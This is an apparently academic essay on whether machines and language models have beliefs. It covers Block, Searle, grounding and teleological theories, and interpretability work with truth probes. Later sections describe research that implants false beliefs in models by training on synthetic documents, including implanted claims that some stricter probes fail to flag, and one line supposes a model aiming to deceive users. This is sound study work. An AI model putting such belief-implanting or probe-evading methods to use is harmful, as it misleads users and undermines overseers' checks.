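Behavior is strong evidence of the right inner states but not proof, as Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) tried to show with a machine that passes the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time and tries to tell them apart. Block imagined that programmers list every possible conversation of that length and store those in which the machine's side sounds sensible. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It never works anything out, so Block concluded that it had no intelligence.

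Block was answering functionalists who said they wouldn't think a valued colleague any less intelligent if the colleague's head turned out to be full of little men following instructions. They held that inner differences are irrelevant to intelligence if they never affect actual or potential behavior. Block's machine is meant to show that such differences are relevant.

The table would be enormous. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>4,699</sup>, possible conversations of 1,000 tokens. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Leaving out the silly conversations doesn't help much. If the judge types half of the tokens and the machine stores only one reply to each thing the judge could type, the table still needs about 10<sup>2,349</sup> entries.

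So nobody will ever build this machine, and any real machine that can hold such conversations must produce its replies in some other way. A language model with a trillion weights stores only 10<sup>12</sup> numbers, so it has to reuse them across a vast number of conversations. It could still have memorized some common exchanges. But if it does well on a wide range of questions that nobody could have predicted, that is good evidence that it isn't just looking up answers, though not that it works the way a person does.

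The size of the table also doesn't refute Block's argument. He replies, in a passage quoted in the notes to the podcast episode *The Mind as Computer*, that his machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviorists usually offered their view as an analysis of the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample doesn't have to be something we could build. The notes also raise the objection that any such finite machine must fail to act like a believer in some situation. For example, a table of 1,000-token conversations has no reply once the judge types past that length. A superficialist could therefore deny that the machine has all the dispositions of a believer. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the programmers could have made the table long enough for a human lifetime, and people don't talk forever either.

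A table of text also can't respond to rain, only to messages about rain. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version with a body. A computer takes over from a person's brain, communicates with the nerves by radio, and contains a huge number of three-column spreadsheets. At every moment it finds the body's current sensory state in the first column of the open sheet, then reads what the muscles should do from the second column and which sheet to open next from the third. This is a far larger version of the drinks machine's table, with sheets in place of states A and B. The body behaves just as it would have with its old brain, so it still picks up an umbrella when the sky gets dark.

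Philosophers disagree about what analytic functionalism implies here. Pelczar classes Lewis with those who care only about how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, and who would therefore grant that the spreadsheets sustain a mind. Pelczar himself defends a theory of this general type. Block says Lewis's functionalism also requires inner states with the right causal relations. Block's reading seems to fit Lewis's method better, because Lewis's Ramsey sentences give belief and desire separate variables. The open spreadsheet, like state A of the drinks machine, is the machine's whole state, so there is no separate state for "it will rain" that could combine with different desires at different times. Someone could collect all the sheets on which the body acts as if rain were coming and call the collection a belief, but it's hard to see what the collection itself would cause.

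### Block's dilemma

The lookup machine is a reason to include some inner detail in the description of belief's role, but it is hard to know how much. Block calls a theory "liberal" if it attributes minds to things that have none, and "chauvinist" if it denies minds to things that have them. He doubts that any version of functionalism can avoid both faults.

A theory that refers to inputs and outputs only by number, as output 1, output 2 and so on, has the most trouble avoiding liberalism. On such a theory, any inputs and outputs will do if they have the right pattern of connections. A very rich man might gain control of Bolivia's economy and arrange its finances so that credits, debits and growth rates affected one another just as his own mental states do. The theory would imply that the economy had a mind like his, which Block considers obviously false.

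More specific descriptions tend toward chauvinism. If inputs and outputs have to be signals in neurons, no ordinary computer could have beliefs, however it reasoned. If they have to be sounds and movements of arms and legs, a creature that communicated by magnetic fields could not have beliefs either.

The same problem arises for inner processes. Block imagines that humans meet Martians, trade with them, and read their novels and scientific journals. Psychologists on both planets then discover that the two species' minds reflect opposite design choices. One stores as much as it can to save on computation, while the other computes as much as it can to save on memory. One reasons from a few axioms with many rules, and the other does the reverse. If psychofunctionalism takes its theory from human psychology, it implies that the Martians have no beliefs, which Block calls crude human chauvinism.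 He allows that matching human psychology in detail is enough for having beliefs, but he doesn't think it is necessary.

One solution would be a "universal" psychology that covered every creature with a mind. But psychologists would need to decide which creatures to study before they had the theory. Block pointed out that other sciences, including genetics and linguistics, began with a rough, intuitive list of cases, which worked well enough. Language models make this harder because people disagree about whether they belong on the list. Psychologists who included them from the start might find very different common features from those who left them out. Block thought nobody could yet say whether a universal psychology was possible.

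The dilemma seems less serious for belief than for pain and other feelings, the subject of Block's most troubling cases. We could require separate inner states that combine with many different beliefs and desires, but leave open how the system stores them and divides the work between memory and computation. On this description the Martians have beliefs and the spreadsheets don't. We could exclude the Bolivian economy by also requiring a belief about rain to have some regular causal connection with rain. But this middle level of detail is still vague, and a critic could fairly ask whether we chose it only because it gives the answers we wanted.

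Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, suggests that the opposing theories may describe different things. He distinguishes the beliefs people attribute to one another in everyday life from the states that some cognitive scientists posit as working parts of the mind. He compares beliefs to colors. Surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same, and the same surface can look different to different people. In a photograph of a dress that became famous online, about 60% of people see white and gold stripes, and about 30% see blue and black. So the colors we see aren't simply the ways that surfaces reflect light, although physicists may have good reasons to study both. Similarly, interpretationism could be right about everyday beliefs even if psychofunctionalism were right about the states that cognitive science studies. A machine might then have everyday beliefs without having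 the scientific kind. The drawback is that, on Curry's view, everyday beliefs exist only in relation to those who attribute them, so whether a machine believed something would depend partly on the people around it.

### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to AI systems that already exist. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that gives it a memory and a routine for making plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues described in 2023, which live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent works as follows:

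1. It begins with a backstory in English that gives its job, relationships and goals.
2. As it moves around the town, the program records what is happening nearby as English sentences in a long file called the memory stream.
3. Because the file gets long, the language model (gpt-3.5-turbo) scores the memories for importance and picks out the ones relevant to the situation.
4. The model draws more general conclusions from these memories, for example about the agent's values and relationships.
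5. It writes a detailed plan for the day, which it can change if something unexpected happens. The conclusions and plans also go into the file.

One agent's backstory gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, it met and invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans.

They propose that an agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence saying so, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence such as "You desire that the party goes well". For an interpretationist, the goal of holding a party explains a long series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common. A dispositionalist who doesn't require conscious experience can say that the agent tends to act in ways that would make the party a success if its recorded observations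 were true. Lewis's analytic functionalism gives the same answer almost automatically, because the designers made the sentences work the way common sense says beliefs and desires work. The agent seems to meet even the requirements of Fodor's representationalism, because it stores meaningful sentences that help cause what it does, with English as its language of thought.

Psychofunctionalists may not agree that the agent has beliefs. The agent resembles a person if we describe both as having memories, reflecting on them and making plans. But its memories are lines in a text file, and a network that predicts tokens does its reasoning. Human memory and reasoning presumably work very differently. If the theory of human psychology is detailed enough to include those differences, the agent has no beliefs on their view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say only that a psychofunctionalist may deny that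 the agent has beliefs, which seems right, since a less detailed theory might count it as having them.

Equating beliefs with sentences in the file causes two problems. First, a sentence can't affect the agent until the program retrieves it. If the file lists the café as closed but the program doesn't retrieve that line, the agent may walk to the café anyway. People forget things too, so a single lapse would not prove much, but an agent that did this constantly would lack the dispositions of a believer. Second, the file leaves out most of what the agent takes for granted. It may contain no sentence about cafés selling coffee, but the model will plan as if they do, because it learned this in training. If that counts as a belief, it must be somewhere in the model's weights rather than in the file.

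An experimenter could test how far a particular sentence functions as a belief by editing it. Suppose the file says that the party starts at five, and someone changes this to six. The sentence is doing much of what a belief does if the agent then arrives later, tells its guests the new time and moves its other appointments, but not if the agent repeats the new time when asked and still turns up at five.

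For a psychofunctionalist, this test could never settle the matter by itself, because whether AI systems have beliefs would also depend on whether their designs come to resemble the human one in the ways the psychological theory requires. Engineers might discover a completely different design that was better than people at working out what is true, but on this view the system would still believe nothing. For a superficialist, a change of design matters only if it changes what the system is disposed to do (or to experience, on Schwitzgebel's view). If a second Smallville agent had no text file and kept everything in its weights, but would plan the same party and respond in the same way to every change of circumstances, Dennett would attribute the same beliefs to both agents. He could still find it useful to look inside them, because nobody can test an agent in every circumstance, and its design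 may suggest how it would behave in the others.

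## Could a machine play the whole role and still believe nothing?

Some philosophers would deny that a machine had beliefs even if its states responded to evidence, combined in reasoning and guided action just as a person's do. They disagree about what it would lack: an understanding of its own symbols, contact with the things its states concern, a history that gave those states the function of tracking the world, or consciousness. A machine could have some of these and lack others. For example, a robot that checks the sky with a camera and fetches its umbrella is in contact with the weather, but it may not be conscious.

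### The Chinese room

The best-known argument of this kind began as a response to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. The group gave the program background information about restaurants so that it could fill in what a story left out. If a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, the program could work out that he didn't eat it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) denied that this program, or any other, understood anything. He was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

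Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, and they identify symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call some of the incoming symbols "questions" and the outgoing ones "answers". The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The argument, which appears in a slightly shorter form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, goes like this:

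1. If strong AI is true, some program would give an understanding of Chinese to anything that ran it.
2. Searle could run that program himself by following the rules.
3. He would still not understand Chinese.
4. So no program gives an understanding of Chinese to everything that runs it, and strong AI is false.

Searle meant this to apply to belief as well as understanding. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, whatever the shape of the symbols people use to express it. He argued that a program responds only to the shapes, and that it has a syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meanings for them).

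The most common response, the systems reply, is that Searle only does the job of a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules, do every calculation in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger".

This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher David Cole challenged the assumption by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and thought only in Chinese. He could still understand English and no Chinese. Cole also pointed out that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had for breakfast, the answers wouldn't describe Searle or draw on his memories. So if running the program produced understanding, it would belong to a different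 mind from Searle's.

A defender of AI can use this point to reject step 1. The right program might create a mind that understands Chinese, even if whoever runs it doesn't. I think this defeats the argument as a proof, but it doesn't show that such a mind would exist. Searle complained that the systems reply simply assumes it would.

Searle's original room doesn't fill the whole role of belief because, like Block's table of conversations, it responds only to text. The robot reply is to put the computer in a body with a camera and limbs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He concludes that the robot has no beliefs either.

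Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program isn't enough for belief, but he thought Searle's response to the robot reply was a fallacy. A machine might need the right causal connections between its symbols and the world. A connection that runs through a man with a rulebook may not be the right kind, but it doesn't follow that no connection would work. This is a good answer, but Fodor still had to specify the right connections, which he admitted nobody could yet do.

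In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagines a man who runs this program by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thinks it is obvious that neither the man, the pipes, nor the two together understand Chinese. He says the program copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

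Searle does think that some machines can have beliefs, since he regards brains as machines. He says an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and perhaps one with a different chemistry could too. He treats the question about chemistry as empirical, like whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. So he could accept that a patient still had beliefs after a surgeon replaced every neuron with an electronic device, as long as the devices had the causal powers that belief requires. But he never identifies those powers, so it's hard to see how anyone could check whether silicon has them or be sure that water pipes don't.

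Searle also concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to attribute beliefs to it. He thinks we would stop once we learned that a program explained its behavior. But neuroscientists may one day explain human behavior in terms of neurons, and few people would then conclude that humans have no beliefs. So Searle also needs to show that explaining behavior by a program rules out belief in a way that explaining it by neurons does not. The Chinese room was supposed to show this.

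### Simulation and duplication

Searle thinks defenders of strong AI confuse simulating something with duplicating it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Functionalists can reply that this depends on what is being simulated. Simulated rain isn't rain because it contains no water. But if a computer "simulates" a chess player by sending legal moves to an opponent, and it checkmates her, it seems to have played chess, not merely simulated it. Functionalists think belief is like chess in this respect. If a pattern of causes and effects makes a state a belief, then a good enough copy of that pattern is also a belief.

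Even for a functionalist, simulating a belief doesn't always produce one. Suppose a program simulates a whole town, including a resident who sees simulated clouds and picks up a simulated umbrella. Real rain has no effect on anything in the program, so no state in it plays the role of a belief about real rain. If engineers then use the resident's part of the program to control a robot, real clouds can cause states in the program, and those states can make the robot pick up a real umbrella. The robot could then have a real belief about the weather, if those states also play the rest of the role of belief.

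Searle anticipated the related defense that minds process information and storms don't, so a computer that processes the same information as a mind duplicates what matters. He replied that "information" is ambiguous. People doing arithmetic know what the numerals mean, but a computer that prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" doesn't know that "4" means 4. The computer does process information in a looser sense, because it takes something in, transforms it and puts something out, but stomachs and hurricanes do that too.

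I don't think this should worry a functionalist about belief, who can accept the looser sense of "processing information" and deny that such processing is enough for belief. A stomach has no states that combine with one another and with desires to produce actions. The rainstorm example therefore doesn't settle whether belief depends on particular causal powers, the way rain depends on water.

### Contact with the world

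Other critics would accept that a suitable robot could have beliefs but think that a machine trained only on text is missing something. Stevan Harnad described their worry in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols could have a meaning for the system itself and not just for the people who read them. Someone who knew no Chinese could hardly learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

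Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a more elaborate example in 2020. A very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages people send. It has never seen a tree, but it knows how the islanders use the word "tree". Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus wouldn't understand what a catapult is or be able to predict how it works.

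Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that text does connect a language model to the world, though indirectly. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects the model's internal states during training. A representation also doesn't always need to be an effect of what it represents. A barometer's reading can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since falling air pressure causes both.

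They also suggest that the octopus might work out what lies behind the messages, as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. They don't claim to know whether it represents the catapult. They think that depends on what happens inside the octopus, such as whether it has an internal state that mirrors the catapult's structure and affects its predictions.

This last reply seems stronger to me than the one about causal chains. A chain of causes also connects cats to a printed page about cats, and the page has no beliefs. People form beliefs about things they know only from text, such as Julius Caesar's assassination, but a skeptic can point out that they had already seen people and knives, while a text-only model starts with no such experience. The patterns in text may also leave some meanings open. A model could learn from text that red is more similar to orange than to yellow,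 but as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, different sets of properties can share the same structure. It isn't clear how much of this ambiguity would remain in a model that had learned how color words relate to words for blood, grass, paint and everything else.

The objection also applies to fewer systems than it once did. Many models now take in images as well as text, and Google's PaLM-E connected a language model to a robot arm that could pick out a bag of potato chips on request. This begins to answer critics who think belief requires contact with the world, but it wouldn't satisfy Searle, who argued that a camera just gives the computer more symbols.

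### History and purpose

Teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske helped develop, explain what a state represents by the job it acquired in the past. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. The states represent such objects because they helped earlier toads catch flies, so natural selection favored toads that had them. These theories also explain how a representation can be wrong. If one of these states occurs when nothing is in front of the toad, it is failing to do its job, just as a diseased heart fails to pump properly.

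Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment is a difficult case for these theories. Lightning kills Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and takes an umbrella when the sky gets dark. Because none of the copy's states has a history of selection or learning, a strict teleological theory implies that it believes nothing at first.

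Millikan and Dretske accepted this conclusion. Davidson also denied that Swampman had thoughts, but his reason was that Swampman had never learned the words he used or met the people he seemed to recognize. Others find the conclusion hard to accept, because Davidson's friends could predict Swampman's behavior as well as they had predicted Davidson's. On Schwitzgebel's view, a believer's history matters only if having the right dispositions requires it. A teleologist can reply that a theory of belief should explain real creatures, and that a strange verdict about one extremely unlikely creature is a minor drawback. Swampman might also acquire beliefs fairly soon, since Dretske allowed that learning can give a state its content.

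A language model does have a history, its training, which Goldstein and Levinstein argue is a form of selection because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals reproduce. Mutations are random, while the training procedure calculates which changes to the weights will reduce the error. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes set a standard by which a state can succeed or fail.

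It's harder to say what training selects *for*. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" say that training rewards them for predicting the next word, not for representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could help a model predict the next word. A model that represented some physics, for example, would better predict the text of a physics book. Similarly, evolution favored toads that reproduced, but some of their states still acquired the function of tracking prey because this helped them survive.

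But pre-training also rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes. If most writers repeat a myth, a state that tracks what people say may reduce prediction error more than one that tracks the truth. Training could therefore give some of a model's states the function of tracking the world and others the function of tracking opinion. A teleologist would need to examine particular states to find out which function each one had.

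Swampman also has a counterpart among machines. If a faulty disk filled up with random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly, the two models would give the same answers to every question, with the same probabilities, but a strict teleologist could attribute beliefs only to the trained one. The teleologist could presumably also attribute beliefs to an ordinary copy of the trained model, because the copy's weights would owe their values to training, as a young toad's eyes owe their structure to its ancestors' success.

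### Does belief have to feel like anything?

A machine could have the right history and good sensors but no conscious experience. In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies holds that to believe something is to feel convinced that it is true or, for standing beliefs, just to be disposed to feel that way. He argued in earlier work that this disposition is necessary for belief, and he now argues that it is also sufficient. If it is necessary, a machine with no experiences would believe nothing.

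His argument for sufficiency starts from the rational standards that apply to beliefs, such as the standard that beliefs should fit what a person perceives. These standards closely match the three parts of belief's functional role. Lewis thought a state had to come reasonably close to meeting these standards to be a belief at all.

Smithies imagines a man, Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. Karl has almost no evidence for this, isn't anxious about his spouse, and doesn't try to call the police. His conviction has none of the usual causes and effects of a belief. Smithies thinks Karl is obviously irrational, and that we can't explain why unless his conviction is a belief. If he were only imagining an impostor, the lack of evidence wouldn't be a fault. Smithies concludes that functionalism is chauvinist, because it denies beliefs to people whose minds work abnormally.

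Lewis answered cases like this by saying that a madman could have a belief if he was in a physical state that normally plays the role of that belief in creatures of his kind. Smithies objects that we can imagine a mad Martian who is the only member of his kind. Lewis's theory implies that this Martian has no beliefs, although a duplicate of him in a population of normal Martians might have them. Lewis found this counterintuitive but saw no better option for a functionalist.

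Even if Smithies is right about Karl, the case shows only that a state can be a belief without playing the functional role of belief. The question for an unconscious machine is whether a state can play that role without being a belief. Karl's case doesn't settle this, because someone could consistently say that both Karl and the machine have beliefs. To deny that the machine has beliefs, Smithies needs his earlier claim that a disposition to feel conviction is necessary for belief.

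Smithies's argument about rational standards could count against that claim. He says that any mental state subject to the rational standards for belief is a belief. If a nursing robot sees someone move a patient's pills but still goes to the old drawer, we might well criticize it for ignoring the evidence, as we would a human nurse. Smithies could answer that an unconscious robot can malfunction but can't be irrational. He makes a similar point about the rules of grammar that people's brains represent without their knowledge: people aren't irrational when those representations fail to cohere with their beliefs. But the robot's state guides its plans and answers in a way that those rules don't, so he would need a further argument to show that the two cases are alike.

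Schwitzgebel's disagreement with Smithies is mainly about Karl. He thinks a feeling of conviction isn't enough for belief unless suitable dispositions to act and react come with it. But he agrees that experience matters, so for systems that may have none he falls back on "belief*", which covers only the other dispositions. He suggests that a language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

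- It consistently gives that answer when someone asks.
- It often makes use of the fact when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies something that obviously follows from it.
- It combines the fact with its other beliefs* to reach conclusions that matter to what it is writing.
- It keeps doing all this unless it receives new evidence that the fact is false.

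Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 often failed to meet these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. He was more willing to attribute beliefs* about very familiar facts, such as the one about Paris. Newer models may well do better on the periodic table. None of the conditions involves experience, so researchers can test for belief* without first finding out whether a model is conscious.

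## Do language models have internal states that work like beliefs?

Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* concern what a model writes. Researchers can also look for the internal states that produce the writing, because they can read every activation in a language model, change any of them and run the same text again. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recommends studying these internal states, partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on language models.

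One of those ways is to pay people for good forecasts. Under a scheme called the Brier score, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*<sup>2</sup> dollars if it stays dry. Someone with a credence of 0.7 can expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and 70 cents from announcing 1. Forecasters can expect to earn the most by announcing their actual credence. A language model can't collect the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for anyone to work out their beliefs from behavior alone. That is less true of models that now carry out long tasks with software tools, but researchers can still examine the inside of a model far more easily than the inside of a brain.

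### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that a model uses to mark a sentence as true or false, and that then affects what the model writes. They propose four criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about things the model ought to know. A state that tracked only how often words appear together would fail, because it might mark "Penguins can fly" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein require truth, not just reasonableness, because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, so a sentence like "Humans have free will" can't be used to test it.

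Coherence requires the state to stay consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that they could read from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. Their test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would score about 50%. Azaria and Mitchell had therefore not found a general marker of truth. Coherence alone isn't enough, because a state that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be coherent without being the model's view of the real world.

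Uniformity requires the same state to mark truths across subjects. A state that marked truths about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model that kept track of truth differently in every subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could find them with a single method. Dennett would presumably see no reason to demand uniformity.

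The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. A state could be accurate, coherent and uniform and still fail this criterion if it had no effect on what the model wrote.

### Reading a state is not the same as finding its use

Most searches for such states use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information off a network's activations. To build one that detects truth, researchers typically do the following:

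1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false and label them.
2. They run each statement through the language model and save the activations from one layer, usually those for the last token. The model's own weights don't change.
3. They give the probe these activations and the labels, but not the statements. The probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A standard procedure adjusts the coefficients until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0.
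4. They test the probe on new statements, preferably about different subjects.

If a layer had only two activations, the coefficients might be 1 and −1. A statement with activations of 3 and 1 would have a total of 2, which converts to 0.88, and one with activations of 1 and 3 would total −2, which converts to 0.12. The coefficients define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the method is the same.

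A probe's good score shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't use that information to pick up a cup. The probe may also have found something that correlates with truth in the test sentences, such as how easy a statement is to verify online.

To check whether a model uses an internal state, researchers can change the activations that encode it and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The experimenter pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. This kind of test is harder for belief than for grammar. If an experimenter changes the state for "people"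 from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to write "is" next. The effects of changing a belief are harder to predict because they depend on the system's goals. Even a model whose goal was to deceive its users would benefit from true beliefs.

### Othello and the truth direction

An experiment with the board game Othello made this method famous. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never showed it a board or told it the rules. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white, and the best probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% of squares on a network with random weights, so the probe's own training can't account for all of its accuracy on Othello-GPT.

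Li and colleagues also changed the activations so that a probe would read a different board, for example one with a black disc in place of a white one. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It was therefore using something like a record of the board, since a system that had only memorized common sequences of moves would not be expected to respond this way. But Othello-GPT used this record only to predict legal moves. Nothing in it could combine the record with different goals, as an agent combines its belief about rain with a wish to stay dry or to get wet.

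Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a similar record of truth in general-purpose language models. One of their methods was to subtract a model's average activations for false statements from its average activations for true ones, which gives a "truth direction". They asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and found that they could change the answer by moving the activations along this direction. This is some evidence that the models use the record, but only in the narrow task of labeling statements as true or false.

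Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that some of the main Othello results have generalized, and that sufficiently large models seem to have a clear linear structure for truth. But Marks and Tegmark had already found that the direction representing truth could differ between closely related statements, such as affirmative and negative sentences about cities. More recent work by Bürger and colleagues suggests that models use two directions, a general one and one that reverses when a sentence contains a negation.

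If the general direction is *g* and the reversing one is *r*, then truth moves an affirmative sentence by *g* + *r* and a negative sentence by *g* − *r*. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will learn the direction *g* + *r*. If *g* and *r* are at right angles and equally long, *g* + *r* is also at right angles to *g* − *r*, so the probe can't distinguish true negative sentences from false ones. This may partly explain why Azaria and Mitchell's probes did so badly on negations. If so, the models had a usable marker of truth that the original probes were poorly designed to find.

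### Implanting false beliefs

Another way to study belief is to give a model a new one and see how far its effects spread. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, chose 24 false claims and tried to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B believe them, usually one at a time. The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

- Nine were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law or that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).
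- Five were subtle, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Five were invented events from before the model's training data ended, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down an offer to join the LIV tour in 2022.
- Five were invented events from after that date, so the model had seen nothing to contradict them.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by another language model. The second was direct editing, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as "350°F" with "450°F". The third was to train the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim (about 20 million tokens), including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't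 mention the claim constantly.

| | Prompting | Direct editing | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model apply the claim in related tasks? | Usually, but less for egregious claims | Rarely | Usually, but less for egregious claims |
| Does it keep the claim under challenge? | Often not | Rarely | Usually, except for some egregious claims |
| Does an ordinary truth probe read the claim as true? | Usually, except for the most egregious claims | Seldom | Usually, except for the most egregious claims |
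| Does the claim escape a stricter probe? | No | No | Yes for every event after the cutoff and 3 of the 5 before it |

Tests on related tasks show most clearly how a belief differs from a memorized sentence. After implanting the claim about cakes, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Maintenance spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. The model often used 450°F without any reminder. The false law of gravity affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the implanted claims held up just as well in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so the model had learned more than English phrases.

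The researchers then challenged the claims. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually defended it. Extra reasoning made little difference. Another model, Qwen3-32B, was tested with up to about 1,200 tokens of thinking and changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

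This stubbornness isn't obviously a sign of belief, since beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. When the researchers pointed out that a claim conflicted with other facts, the models often replied vaguely that it required "a nuanced understanding". They conceded much more often when a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search result that supported the false claim misled the original model about as easily. So the models responded to evidence, but were poor at judging whether to trust it.

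The models were no more careful during training. Putting a notice at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened only the egregious beliefs, although the model could easily recognize the notice when asked about it. Training the model instead on conversations with instructions to pretend that the claim was true didn't make it believe the claim. A person who read 40,000 articles with such a notice on each would probably learn about the hoax without believing it. These states therefore resemble human beliefs less in how they form than in how they affect reasoning and action.

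The training worked better when the original model gave the false answer a higher probability, and this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation on most of the tests. Belief in the more plausible claims usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while egregious claims benefited from more. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same total amount of training, the model's rate of believing this claim on open questions fell from 80% to 50%. The high scores for recent events are weaker evidence, because the original model often gave a higher probability to the invented versions than to the surprising real events.

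Slocum and colleagues also used two kinds of probe. They trained one, an ordinary truth probe, on 200 statements about, for example, whether a name belonged to a company or an artist. This probe usually classified the implanted false claims as true and the real facts as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which often dropped the claims under pressure. An ordinary truth probe therefore can't distinguish a stable belief from a claim that a model accepts only temporarily.

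For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 ordinary facts. They trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested them on the one left out. The probes flagged most of the false claims. The researchers take a probe's failure to flag a false claim as the best sign that the model genuinely believes it. They don't treat every success as a sign of disbelief, because the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

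### Believing what the prompt says

Prompting takes much less compute than training a model again for every claim, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make it work better. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims. Each document followed a prompt that stated its claim in a special slot. They then put unseen claims in the slot and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the results were lower on two public collections of false facts.

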